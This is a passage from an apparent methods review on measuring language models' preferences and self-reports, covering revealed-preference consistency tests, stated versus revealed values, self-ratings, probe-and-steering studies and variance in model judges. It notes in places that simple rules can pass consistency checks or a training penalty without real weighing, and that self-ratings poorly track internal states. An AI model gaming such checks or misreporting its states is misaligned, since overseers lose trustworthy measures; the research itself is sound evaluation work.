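The two larger models scored close to 1 in every version, so this test can no longer distinguish between them. The two small models' scores still depended heavily on the format. Wang and colleagues do not report a version with reversed prices, which reduced consistency the most in two of the four tasks in 2023, and none of these four models is current. The results show that larger models had overcome one known weakness, with fixed options, by 2025, but not whether they had overcome the other, with reversed prices.

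Studies disagree about whether role prompts make models less consistent. Wang and colleagues gave the models 14 personas, including occupations with lists of typical duties, and found no significant effect on consistency in any of 112 comparisons. The same personas changed about a third of the models' decisions in games about sharing, cooperation and risk. These results are compatible, because a model can have different preferences under each persona and still choose consistently within each one. By contrast, Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, tested agents in specialist roles, such as biotechnology expert and economist, and Andrews reports that compliance with GARP fell substantially. Running both sets of role prompts on the same models and budgets would show whether the roles or something else caused the difference.

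### Budgets for moral questions

The test doesn't require real goods or prices, only limits on what the model can choose. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied it to five moral statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm. Models rated their agreement from 0 to 5, but each round allowed only certain combinations of answers. One round might require:

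2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12

Agreeing one point more with statement 1 then means agreeing two points less with the others in total. In other rounds, the limit applied to some statements' distance from 5 instead of from 0. This matters because more agreement isn't always better, whereas more food usually is. Seror combined 32 starting points with five sets of weights to get 160 rounds. In each round, the model chose from up to 100 combinations drawn at random from those that met the limit, because models often made arithmetic errors when they had to find a valid combination themselves.

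Even a consistent model could violate GARP, because a random list may leave out the combination the model would have chosen. Seror compared each model's CCEI with the CCEIs of 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. A model passed at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random choosers scored at least as high.

Of 39 models from 2024, seven passed at this level. About two would be expected to pass by chance, so some of them probably chose consistently. But the study doesn't show which ones, and the seven include the tiny Llama 3.2 1B. The other 32 could not be distinguished from random choosers. Several models chose "Option 1" in every round, and one added a note that its choice was random. The study is stronger evidence that the method can be extended to moral questions than that the models had stable moral preferences.

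### Consistency as an evaluation or training signal

A GARP test needs only made-up budgets and a model's own answers, so it is cheap to run on a large scale. Andrews proposes using 1 − CCEI as a penalty that a developer could report as an evaluation result or add to the usual training objective:

Total loss = task loss + λ × (1 − CCEI)

The weight λ determines how much consistency counts. A developer would generate many budgets in different settings, such as groceries, retirement savings or working time. They would test consistency only within one role at a time, since a cautious retiree and a young investor should make different choices. Andrews's paper develops the theory but reports no training experiment.

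Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, see practical difficulties with the penalty. It might interfere with training in unexpected ways, and λ has to be chosen somehow. They also cite a 2022 study by Nitsch and others, which found that the CCEI is highly sensitive to test design. Their alternative is to train on consistent examples. For each round, a program draws random purchases until it finds one that, together with the earlier ones, satisfies GARP.

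Aguiar and Kashaev generated 50,000 artificial consumers in this way, with 50 rounds each, and trained Chronos-2 on them. Chronos-2 is a model that forecasts series of numbers and does not process language. They then tested its predictions for 154 real people who had divided budgets among three assets. Its average error was 31% lower than the original model's for the next purchase and 17% to 18% lower over the next 5 to 15 purchases.

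The improvement is interesting because only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. But a comparison with the original model can't show how much of the improvement comes from consistency, because the artificial data also taught Chronos-2 that spending always adds up to the budget. A model trained on random purchases that use up the budget would be a useful control.

### Simple rules that pass perfectly

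A model can pass every GARP test without weighing anything. The table shows what some simple rules would buy with $20.

| Rule | At prices (2, 1) | At prices (1, 2) | Utility function that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend the same on each good | (5, 10) | (10, 5) | x × y |
| Spend everything on the cheaper good | (0, 20) | (20, 0) | x + y |
| Buy the same amount of each | (6.7, 6.7) | (6.7, 6.7) | The smaller of x and y |
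| Spend everything on the first good | (10, 0) | (20, 0) | x |

Each rule gives the best affordable bundle for some utility function at all prices, so its CCEI is always 1. The correlation with prices detects the last two rules because their relative quantities never change, but equal spending gives a perfect correlation of −1. A model that splits every family's budget equally between food and lottery tickets would therefore pass both checks, as would a model that consistently prefers harmful outcomes.

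*The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility* notes that, in animals, satisfying the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) neither requires reasoning nor proves that any took place.

GPT-3.5's high scores may be an example. Chen and colleagues estimated the preferences behind its choices with this utility function, or a closely related one for risk and time:

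U = [α x^ρ + (1 − α) y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α is 0.5 if both goods matter equally. In the risk task, α applies to the asset with the higher payoff. A higher ρ means the chooser is more willing to substitute one good for the other.

| Goods | α, GPT-3.5 | α, people | ρ, GPT-3.5 | ρ, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.508 | 0.618 | 0.488 | 0.335 |
| Time | 0.504 | 0.513 | 0.466 | 0.981 |
| Social | 0.512 | 0.735 | 0.520 | 0.330 |
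| Food | 0.501 | 0.583 | 0.491 | 0.386 |

People's preferences differed between the tasks, but GPT-3.5's estimates were always close to α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5. At exactly these values, the best bundle satisfies x/y = (p_y/p_x)², so the ratio of spending on the two goods is p_y/p_x. This is also the ratio of the two numbers in the prompt. If 1 point buys 0.6 units of one good or 0.4 of the other, the best split of 100 points is 60 on the first and 40 on the second. GPT-3.5 could therefore have produced its results by dividing the points in proportion to the numbers in the prompt, whether they concerned tomatoes or a stranger's income.

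This explanation is inferred from the published averages, which could also come from a mixture of rules. It fits part of what happened when the prices were reversed. Dividing points in proportion to prices buys equal amounts of both goods, which would explain why relative prices hardly mattered for risk and time. But buying equal amounts never violates GARP, so the model's choices must also have become less regular.

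Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 fell back on 50-50 splits when the wording was unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always split its points equally would have a CCEI of 1. Violations can occur when a model switches between rules. Suppose it has $36 to spend on two goods. At prices of $3 and $1, it spends the same amount of money on each good and buys (6, 18). At prices of $4 and $0.50, it buys the same quantity of each and gets (8, 8). The second bundle would have cost $32 at the first prices, and the first bundle would have cost $33 at the second prices. The two choices therefore contradict each other and give a CCEI of 33/36 ≈ 0.92, although following either rule throughout would be perfectly consistent.

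A model trained with Andrews's penalty could bring it to zero by following a simple rule like spending equally on everything, which may be easier to learn than weighing each case. Andrews acknowledges that consistency does not show whether a model's aims are good, and he proposes the penalty only as an addition to other training signals.

### Making simple rules fail

Andrews expects GARP to be more demanding with more than two goods and many more budgets. This makes it harder to pass by chance or with a mixture of rules, but a model that spends equally on every good will pass with any number of goods. Richer goods help only if their descriptions give the model reasons to treat them differently. For example, a household might need to divide its budget between rent, medicine and cinema tickets, or between a printer and ink. As with the valuation of a lake, the researcher can then add a fact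 that a crude rule would ignore, such as a month's supply of medicine already at home, and see whether spending changes.

For choices about risk, a dominance test can catch mistakes that GARP misses. Suppose exactly one of two assets will pay out, and each is equally likely to be the one. The bundles (8, 4) and (4, 8) are then the same gamble, a 50% chance of $8 and a 50% chance of $4. Buying (8, 4) for $20 at prices (2, 1) is a mistake even if the model makes no other purchase, because the same gamble was available for $16.

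*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of the CCEI that measure how much budgets must shrink before the choices fit stricter standards. One standard is dominance, which means never accepting a gamble when a clearly better one is affordable. Another is expected utility. A model that always puts everything on the first asset has an ordinary CCEI of 1. But at prices (2, 1), it pays $20 for (10, 0) when the equivalent (0, 10) costs $10, so its score on the dominance version is at most 0.5.

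Equal spending and buying only the cheaper asset still pass, because a moderately risk-averse investor might do the first and a risk-neutral investor the second. Changing the probabilities is more revealing. Suppose both assets cost $1, the budget is $20, and the first asset pays out with a probability of 75%. Splitting the money equally guarantees $10. Most investors would prefer to buy 11 units of the first asset and 9 of the second, which gives $10.50 on average and never less than $9. A model that splits equally whatever the probabilities is not taking them into account.

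A model's choices can also be consistent within each wording of a prompt while its preferences change between wordings. Suppose a model always spends 75% of its budget on the first good under one wording and 25% under another. Its CCEI is 1 for each wording, but how much it values the first good depends on the prompt. Fitting the spending share or α separately for each wording would show this.

Andrews suggests pooling the answers to several descriptions of the same kind of problem in one GARP test, so that contradictions between them count as violations. For example, a model buys (7.5, 5) at prices (2, 1) under the first wording and (5, 7.5) at prices (1, 2) under the second. Both times it paid $20 when the other bundle would have cost $17.50, so the pooled CCEI is 0.875. The prices have to differ between the wordings because different answers to an identical budget count as indifference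 under GARP.

A pooled CCEI should be compared with one computed from the same number of rounds. Adding rounds can only lower the score or leave it unchanged, because each new purchase may create a worse cycle. If a researcher compares 250 rounds in ten wordings with 25 rounds in one, random variation could produce the whole difference. A fairer test would, for example, repeatedly compare 25 rounds drawn from all ten wordings with 25 from a single wording. Seror took a similar precaution when pooling answers from seven models to measure how compatible their moral choices were.

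As with the flight choices, the wordings in a pool should differ only in ways that should not change the answer. If the mixed sets then average 0.90 and the single-wording sets average 0.99, the wording is changing the model's preferences.

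## Checking stated numbers against behaviour and internal states

A simple rule can produce answers that pass every consistency test, so researchers also need to know whether a model's numbers predict anything besides other numbers of the same kind. To check this, they have compared models' statements with their choices in concrete situations, their results on tasks, and the activity inside the network. Real payments can't provide this check for a model.

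### Stated values and choices in dilemmas

If a model ranks truthfulness above protection in the abstract, it should usually tell the truth when the two conflict in a specific situation. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues tested this in *Mind the Gap* (2026) with 24 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Claude. They used 16 values, such as privacy, justice and creativity, which an earlier framework had drawn from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI.

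Each model produced two rankings of these values. For the stated ranking, it compared every pair in both orders and five wordings (16 × 15 × 5 = 1,200 questions). For the revealed ranking, it chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, for example as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial. A language model had labelled each action with the values that supported it. Values behind the chosen action scored a win over those behind the rejected one, and the values were then ranked from these wins using Elo ratings, the system used for chess players.

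Mahajan and colleagues then varied the answers a model could give. The forced format required it to pick one side, while the expanded format also allowed "equal" or "it depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings. The table shows how the rank correlation between the two rankings changed.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely (about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
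| Expanded | Forced | Generally higher (about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Expanded | Expanded | Near zero or negative for many models |

When neutral answers were available, the models chose them for 48.2% to 100% of the abstract questions. A model might clearly put protection above creativity but be indifferent between justice and respect. If it is forced to choose, it may keep picking justice for some trivial reason, and the ranking then treats both preferences as equally firm. The expanded format, which allows neutral answers, removes the comparison between justice and respect.

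Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, which left few choices to rank, so the low correlations in the last row don't show that the models acted against their stated values. The same problem can affect the stated ranking. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions, so a model that answers neutrally 90% of the time gives only about 15 usable answers per value.

Conclusions about groups of models also depended on the format. Among 16 models with a published capability score, the more capable models' choices matched their statements more closely in the second protocol (a rank correlation of 0.58), but not in the other two (−0.20 and −0.04).

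### Whether forcing a choice reveals a preference or creates one

Supporters of forced choices argue that a model's priorities show only when two good things conflict. A model that answers "it depends" to everything reveals no priorities, though it will still have to act once deployed. Critics reply that a two-option question makes indifference look like a preference, and that the result is highly sensitive to wording. The format may also change which values rank highest. Mahajan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and others in which models shifted from "protective" to "personal" values when they answered without the two-option format.

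The results support the critics on abstract questions. Leaving out forced answers between "justice" and "respect" brought the stated ranking closer to the choices in dilemmas, which should not have happened if forced answers were as informative as voluntary ones. But wording may explain part of the improvement. The expanded questions were about which value should take priority when two conflict, which is closer to a dilemma than the original framework's question about which is "more important to uphold".

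In the dilemmas, though, forced choices can't be just noise, because a ranking built from random choices would rarely correlate at 0.7 with anything. A detailed situation probably gives a model more to base a choice on than two abstract nouns do, which makes a forced answer to a dilemma more credible. It is still a written answer about an imaginary case rather than an observed action.

Neutral answers are hard to interpret. "It depends" may mean that the question lacks necessary details, that the model finds the options equally good, or that its training encourages caution. Making one option slightly better can help to test the second explanation. A model that found the options equally good should now choose the improved one, so if it still answers "it depends", indifference is not the explanation.

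Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make the models' choices match their stated rankings by putting each model's own ranking into its instructions and telling it to follow the order strictly. The match improved modestly for a few small models but worsened for many others, including all the Claude models. Either the models did not follow the ranking, or they identified different values in a dilemma from the ones it was labelled with. In the second case, part of the gap between stated rankings and choices comes from the labels rather than the models.

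### Self-ratings and task results

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models' ratings of their own work with the correctness of their answers on 38 tasks, from coding and physics to moral judgement. After each answer, the model gave seven ratings from 1 to 10. Four concerned competence: effort, understanding, ability and confidence. Three were affective: how pleasant the task was, whether it helped or hindered the model's goals, and how it affected the model's self-esteem.

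They measured predictive power with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a better rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A rating with no predictive power would score 0.5. Suppose a model reports an effort of 2 and 4 on two correct answers, and of 4 and 7 on two wrong ones. Lower effort should go with success, so three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and one is a tie, which gives an AUROC of 3.5 / 4 = 0.875.

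Effort or ability, rather than confidence, was usually the best predictor. Using the best rating for each model instead of confidence raised the AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, depending on the type of model and the difficulty of the tasks. This somewhat overstates the gain, because confidence is one of the seven ratings, so the best of them can never do worse. But effort came out ahead so often that luck is an unlikely explanation. It did best on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better when the model only had to recall a fact. The affective ratings added almost nothing on their own.

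Self-ratings can also help a model decide when not to answer. In another experiment, the models could decline a hard question, sometimes after considering their likely confidence, effort or ability. The table shows the percentage of answered questions they got right.

| Condition | GPT 5.2 mini | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 38.5 | 28.2 | 38.2 | 52.4 |
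| May decline | 44.8 | 32.2 | 44.4 | 52.5 |
| Considers confidence first | 45.6 | 35.2 | 45.7 | 52.8 |
| Considers effort first | 45.7 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Considers all three first | 45.8 | 41.5 | 53.4 | 53.2 |

Claude and DeepSeek benefited most. Gemini's ratings were informative about its likely errors, but it did not act on that information. A self-rating can therefore predict a model's success without guiding its behaviour.

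Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested whether changing the format changed the ratings. Four models repeated a small set of tasks, either choosing one of ten phrases, from "not at all" to "completely", or rating only one quality per request. The table gives the range across the four models of intraclass correlations between the new and original ratings.

| Rating | Words instead of numbers | One rating at a time |
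|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.78–0.95 | 0.90–0.96 |
| Effort | 0.78–0.89 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Ability | 0.86–0.95 | 0.88–0.97 |
| Understanding | 0.72–0.95 | 0.88–0.95 |
| Pleasantness | 0.69–0.78 | 0.75–0.95 |
| Effect on goals | 0.62–0.83 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Effect on self-esteem | 0.55–0.61 | 0.90–0.96 |

The weaker agreement for the affective ratings may be due to differences between the numerical and verbal scales. The numerical scale for self-esteem ran from a very negative to a very positive effect, whereas the verbal scale covered only how positive the effect was. A model reporting no effect should therefore answer 5 or 6 on the numerical scale and "not at all", which counts as 1, on the verbal scale. The scales for pleasantness and goals differed in the same way, but those for the four competence ratings did not.

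The self-esteem ratings were highly repeatable when the scale stayed the same, but they hardly predicted errors. They could still be valid, because a model need not do worse on tasks that lower its self-esteem. Accuracy is a natural test for ratings of confidence, effort and ability. For pleasantness, a better test would be whether the model picks the tasks it rates as pleasant when free to choose.

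A model's ratings can predict its errors well without self-observation, since the model may have learned which kinds of question are usually hard. Some results suggest that this doesn't fully explain the ratings. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, and the competence ratings mostly remained predictive after Bhattacharyya and colleagues accounted for an outside estimate of difficulty. They treat this as preliminary evidence and take no position on whether the ratings reflect real self-monitoring.

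### Reading a model's internal state

A happiness rating has no correct answer to check it against, so researchers look for a corresponding signal inside the model. As the model processes each token, it produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers to score one concept, such as happiness versus sadness. Steering raises or lowers that score by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations while the model runs.

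If a probe reads only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, its score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2. Steering along the probe's weights with a strength of 2 adds 1.6 and 1.2 to the activations, raising them to 3.6 and 2.2 and the score to 4.2. If the model's rating of its own happiness also rises, the rating depends on something the probe detects.

Martorell (2026) used this method to test numerical self-reports. The first version of the paper, *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, reported encouraging results. Self-ratings from Llama 3.2 3B correlated at 0.40 to 0.76 with probe scores taken before the question, and the correlation was stronger in an 8B model. The current version, retitled *Don't Ask*, covers more models and conversations and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion.

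Martorell tested eight open models: three Llama models (1B, 3B and 8B), four Gemma 3 models (1B, 4B, 12B and 27B) and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user, on topics such as planning a move or coping with a bad performance review. At every turn, Martorell copied the conversation and asked for a rating from 0 to 9 in the copy, so that the questions did not appear in later turns. The ratings covered four concepts: wellbeing ("how happy you are right now"), interest, focus and impulsivity. Martorell used expected scores, which tracked the probes better than single written digits for three of the four concepts.

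To build the wellbeing probe, Martorell had each model answer the same neutral questions under instructions to be sad and under instructions to be happy, then compared the average activations. The other probes used similar opposites. Two checks suggest that the probes work reasonably well. When Martorell steered pairs of answers in opposite directions, another model identified the one steered toward happiness, or the equivalent for another concept, in 63% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and concept. The probes also separated answers written in opposite moods within the conversations, and did so clearly in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and concept.

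### What the question does to the state

Steering changed the ratings in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations. Moving from negative to positive steering raised the average wellbeing rating by 2.1 points and the other three averages by 0.9 to 1.0 points. So the ratings depend on more than a fixed habit or the words of the conversation.

But the effect was not always specific to the probe. Martorell also steered two models in 20 random directions at the same strength. In Llama 3B, the probe moved the rating more than every random direction for interest, focus and impulsivity, but not for wellbeing. In Llama 1B, this was true only for wellbeing.

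A more serious problem is the timing of the state. Martorell compared the ratings with probe scores at three points: in the model's last answer before the question, at the start of its reply to the question, and at the start of its next message in the original conversation, where nobody had asked for a rating. The first three columns of numbers show how many standard deviations the rating rises for each standard deviation rise in the probe score, after removing trends shared by all conversations. The last two show the difference between the probe score at the start of a reply to the question and the score at the start of an ordinary next message, in standard deviations of the next-message score.

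| Concept | Link with state before question | Link after question | Link with next message | Shift from question about the concept | Shift from question about length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 | −2.81 | −2.85 |
| Interest | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 | −5.27 | −5.23 |
| Focus | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −1.10 | −1.44 |
| Impulsivity | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 | +2.96 | +2.74 |

The ratings were almost unrelated to the model's state before the question, which is the state a researcher wants to know about. Across all 32 combinations, the probe explained 1.0% of the within-conversation variation in ratings when applied before the question and 8.4% when applied after it.

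Asking for a rating also changed the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and scores after a question typically had a fifth of their usual spread. Suppose the happiness score at the start of ordinary messages averages 10, with a standard deviation of 2. A shift of −3 standard deviations would lower the average to 4, and the narrower spread would put most scores between 3.6 and 4.4. Almost any difference between a cheerful and a gloomy conversation would be small compared with the shift.

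Asking the model to rate the length of the last response had nearly the same effect as asking about happiness or interest, so the content of the question can't be the main cause. The required format may be the cause, since every question told the model to output only a number, whereas an ordinary message begins with prose. Martorell did not include a question the model could answer in a sentence, so the study can't separate the effect of asking from the effect of having to answer with a number.

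Steering only parts of the text confirmed that timing matters. In Llama 3B, steering the conversation before the question moved the wellbeing, interest and impulsivity ratings by less than 0.05 points, while steering from the question onward produced 88% to 104% of the full effect. Focus was a partial exception, as steering before the question moved its rating by 0.81 points and steering after it moved the rating by 1.86. Asking the model how it had felt while writing its last response hardly improved the link between its ratings and its earlier state.

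The ratings also failed to distinguish one concept from another. A rating was most strongly associated with the probe for the concept in the question in only 9 of 32 cases, about as many as expected by chance. In Llama 3B, the focus rating had an association of 0.67 with the wellbeing probe and 0.03 with the focus probe. It was also unclear whether the ratings described the model itself, because its rating of its own state was related almost as closely to its rating of how the user seemed as to its rating of how "the assistant" seemed.

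Over ten turns, the average wellbeing, interest and focus ratings rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points while the matching probe scores fell. Someone tracking only the ratings would have concluded that the models were becoming happier and more engaged.

### What this means for self-reports

These results suggest that a rating can depend causally on a model's internal activity, but that it is a poor measure of the state the model was in before it was asked. Martorell concludes that researchers should not use a self-report to measure that earlier state unless they have shown that the report tracks it.

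When a rating and a probe disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, because the probe is fallible too. It was trained on answers written under instructions to sound happy or sad, so it may measure tone rather than mood, and a poor match between tone and self-report would then be unsurprising. Martorell replies that a rating which doesn't even follow the tone of the preceding answer is a poor measure of that tone. Other research cited in the paper found that emotion probes respond to the emotions of any character in a text, not only the model's. After the question, the probe may also pick up the number the model is about to write, which would inflate the link between probe and rating.

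The paper's conclusion changed between its two versions, which is another reason for caution. Two quantities that both drift during a conversation will correlate even if they are otherwise unrelated, and the current version removes this drift. But when Martorell left the drift in, 11 of the 32 correlations were significantly negative and only 7 significantly positive, so drift alone doesn't explain the earlier result. The study also used one wording per concept, did not let the models reason first, and ran them in a compressed form that may have affected both measures.

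Larger models' ratings did not match the earlier state any better, but the largest model had only 27 billion parameters. Researchers studying bigger models have asked a different question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and asked the model about its internal state. He chose this method because one can't tell real introspection from plausible invention through conversation alone. The models sometimes noticed the insertion and named the concept correctly. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, its most capable models at the time, did best, but calls the ability "still highly unreliable and limited in scope". It is also much easier to verify that a model has recognised an artificial insertion than that it has accurately rated an ordinary state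 from 0 to 9.

Developers still use numerical self-ratings. According to Martorell, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares the models' ratings of their own sentiment with emotion probes and finds at most moderate correlations. Anthropic took the probe readings only after asking the question. If those models react to rating questions as the eight smaller models did, even a strong correlation would be weak evidence of their state during ordinary use.

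A researcher with access to a model's activations can check this directly by reading the probe in an untouched copy of the conversation and adding a rating question on a neutral subject, such as length, as a control. A useful self-report should follow the untouched reading, respond to steering that stops before the question, and correlate more strongly with its own probe than with the others. Outsiders can't run these checks on closed models, so they have no good grounds for treating a rating of happiness or interest as a measurement of either.

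## Deciding how many calls to make and what to report

Every check in the earlier sections requires extra calls to the model. Which checks are worth running depends on where the error in the number comes from.

| Source of error | How to measure it | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Repeat the same prompt | Average more draws |
| Wording | Ask in several equivalent ways | Average over wordings |
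| Order | Swap the options | Use both orders equally often |
| Scale | Repeat on a second scale | Report the result for each scale |
| Model version | Rerun a fixed set of questions on each version | Record the version and repeat the set after any change |

Repeating one prompt keeps the wording, order, scale and version fixed, so it reduces only the sampling error. Suppose a model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.15 from draw to draw, and changing the wording shifts the average rating by a standard deviation of 0.10. With W wordings and R draws from each, the standard error of the overall average is:

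SE = √(0.10² / W + 0.15² / (W × R))

| Wordings | Draws from each | Total calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.111 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.057 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.018 |

Asking ten wordings once each gives a better estimate than asking one wording a hundred times. A researcher who used only one wording would also underestimate the error, because the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.15 / √100 = 0.015, about a seventh of the true figure.

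Estimating the share of yes votes takes many draws, even when wording has no effect. The standard error of a share p from n draws is √(p(1 − p) / n), which is 0.16 for ten draws when p is near one half. A model that votes yes half the time gives three or fewer yes votes in 17% of ten-draw samples. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 draws.

A fixed prompt can make a judge look perfectly reliable. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a judge scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability coefficient was 1.000, as it would be for any judge that repeats its scores, however bad they are. In simulations of a judge whose scores change only with the prompt's phrasing, using three phrasings lowered the coefficient to 0.865 on average. Three phrasings are enough to show that the scores depend on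 phrasing, but they give only a rough estimate of how much.

### Finding the largest source of error

The right allocation of calls is different if wording matters less than in the example. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends the calculation to averages over N items and M judges. Without the terms for temperature and unexplained interactions, the formula is:

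Variance = σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/W + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(item × wording)/(NW) + σ²(item × judge)/(NM) + σ²(wording × judge)/(WM) + σ²(repeat)/(NWMR)

An interaction such as item × judge means that judges disagree about particular items in ways that overall strictness doesn't explain. Adding items doesn't reduce the wording or judge terms, so a margin of error that ignores them becomes more misleading as the data grow, because it narrows around a number that may be wrong.

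When three judges rated the safety of 141 model responses, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average, and the interaction between item and judge for another 16.7%. Wording alone accounted for under 0.5%, but its interaction with judge added 12.4%, so a study with only one judge could still have a noticeable wording effect. Compared with a single call per item, using three wordings and three judges without repeats took nine calls and cut the standard error by 49%. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats took 120 calls per item and reduced the error by only another 5%. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, by contrast, differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance, so adding questions helped most.

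Messing recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use. In the simple example, a pilot with ten wordings and ten draws of each would give ten averages with a standard deviation of about 0.111. Their variance is 0.0123, of which sampling contributes 0.15² / 10 = 0.0023. The remaining 0.0100 comes from wording, which gives the standard deviation of 0.10 between wordings.

### A protocol for annotating texts

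*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) turns these ideas into a protocol for business researchers who use models to label or score texts. It groups the causes of unwanted variation into five categories.

| Source of variation | Checks | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the quality and rubric | Compare a small sample with expert labels | Concrete examples for every point on the scale |
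| Prompt and context | Paraphrase, swap options, remove names | At least three wordings, one question per prompt, random order |
| Model preferences | Change the assigned role, compare providers | A neutral role and a "cannot judge" option |
| Extraction of the answer | Count invalid answers, test the parser on difficult cases | A fixed list or format of permitted answers |
| System and combination of answers | Rerun a fixed audit set after any change | Recorded versions and a rule for combining answers |

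The researcher fixes the rubric, wordings, number of calls and combination rule before collecting data, then combines the answers in stages, first over repeated draws, then over wordings and finally over models. For single labels, the recommended number of calls is 120 to 200 per text, which comes from drawing 20 answers to each of three to five wordings from each of two models.

The protocol measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would occur by chance:

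κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who agree on 80% of texts when chance would produce 50% have a κ of 0.60. If κ between prompt wordings or between models falls below 0.4, Camuffo and colleagues advise revising the design or having people label the texts. When the labels will be used in a statistical analysis, they also advise having experts label 5% to 10% of the texts.

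Their evidence that such care is needed comes mostly from one pair of business plans. Rearranging the clauses of the question changed the share of choices for one plan by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings. Naming Elon Musk or Peter Thiel as a plan's backer, instead of an unknown person, changed it by 12 to 13 points. The largest shift, 85 points, came from asking the model to answer as an environmental activist instead of the founder, which changes the question as well as its wording. One pair of plans also can't show how large these effects are on typical texts.

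The recommended budget devotes many calls to repeating each wording. With the standard deviations from the earlier example, 60 calls to one model give a standard error of 0.061 when split into three wordings with 20 draws each, but 0.030 when split into 20 wordings with three draws each. When wording has a large effect, it is better to add wordings than repeats, provided the researcher can write that many without changing the meaning.

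### Repeatable judges that judge badly

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show what a repeatability test can miss. They collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 judges across nine providers. They used MT-Bench and RewardBench, the sets of human preferences mentioned earlier, and JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. The table shows six of the judges. The figures for repeatability (1 means identical verdicts on every run) and position bias come from MT-Bench. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts for one position is from 50%, so 0.192 means a judge favoured one position about 69% of the time.

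| Judge | Repeatability | Position bias | κ, MT-Bench | κ, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 0.406 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 0.437 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 0.511 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 0.489 | 0.875 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 0.465 | 0.283 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.917 | 0.004 | 0.461 | 0.720 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge but also the most biased by position. Kimi K2.5 gave contradictory verdicts more often but was far more accurate on JudgeBench. Across all 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B.

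Judges that did well on one benchmark did not necessarily do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked in the top three on all three benchmarks. Rankings vary partly because the judges' κ values span only 0.135 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.604 on JudgeBench, so tiny differences there can change a judge's rank.

Norman and colleagues also warn that raw agreement exaggerates quality, since judges that matched people on about 85% of MT-Bench comparisons had a κ of about 0.48. Chance alone can't explain so large a gap, because if three equally common labels produce chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement gives a κ of 0.78. Most of the difference is probably because the 85% leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while the κ values apparently include them. A researcher should therefore calculate raw agreement and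 κ on the same items.

Their minimum protocol is to report κ, swap the order of the options, run each item at least three times with stored responses disabled, and use at least two different benchmarks. High repeatability counts in a judge's favour only if position bias is low. The audit used one prompt template and suppressed most models' reasoning, so it doesn't show how much wording or reasoning would change the results.

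### What happens when another model is the judge

Without human labels, researchers often check a conclusion by repeating the evaluation with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested this check in a preregistered study, with predictions and analysis fixed in advance. Five judges compared pairs of answers from nine AI systems in 4,000 contests, seeing each pair in both orders. Each contest already had a vote from the person who asked the question.

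They had predicted that each judge would disagree with many individual votes but still rank the systems much as people did. They measured the match between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. They had expected a median τ above 0.8 but found 0.67.

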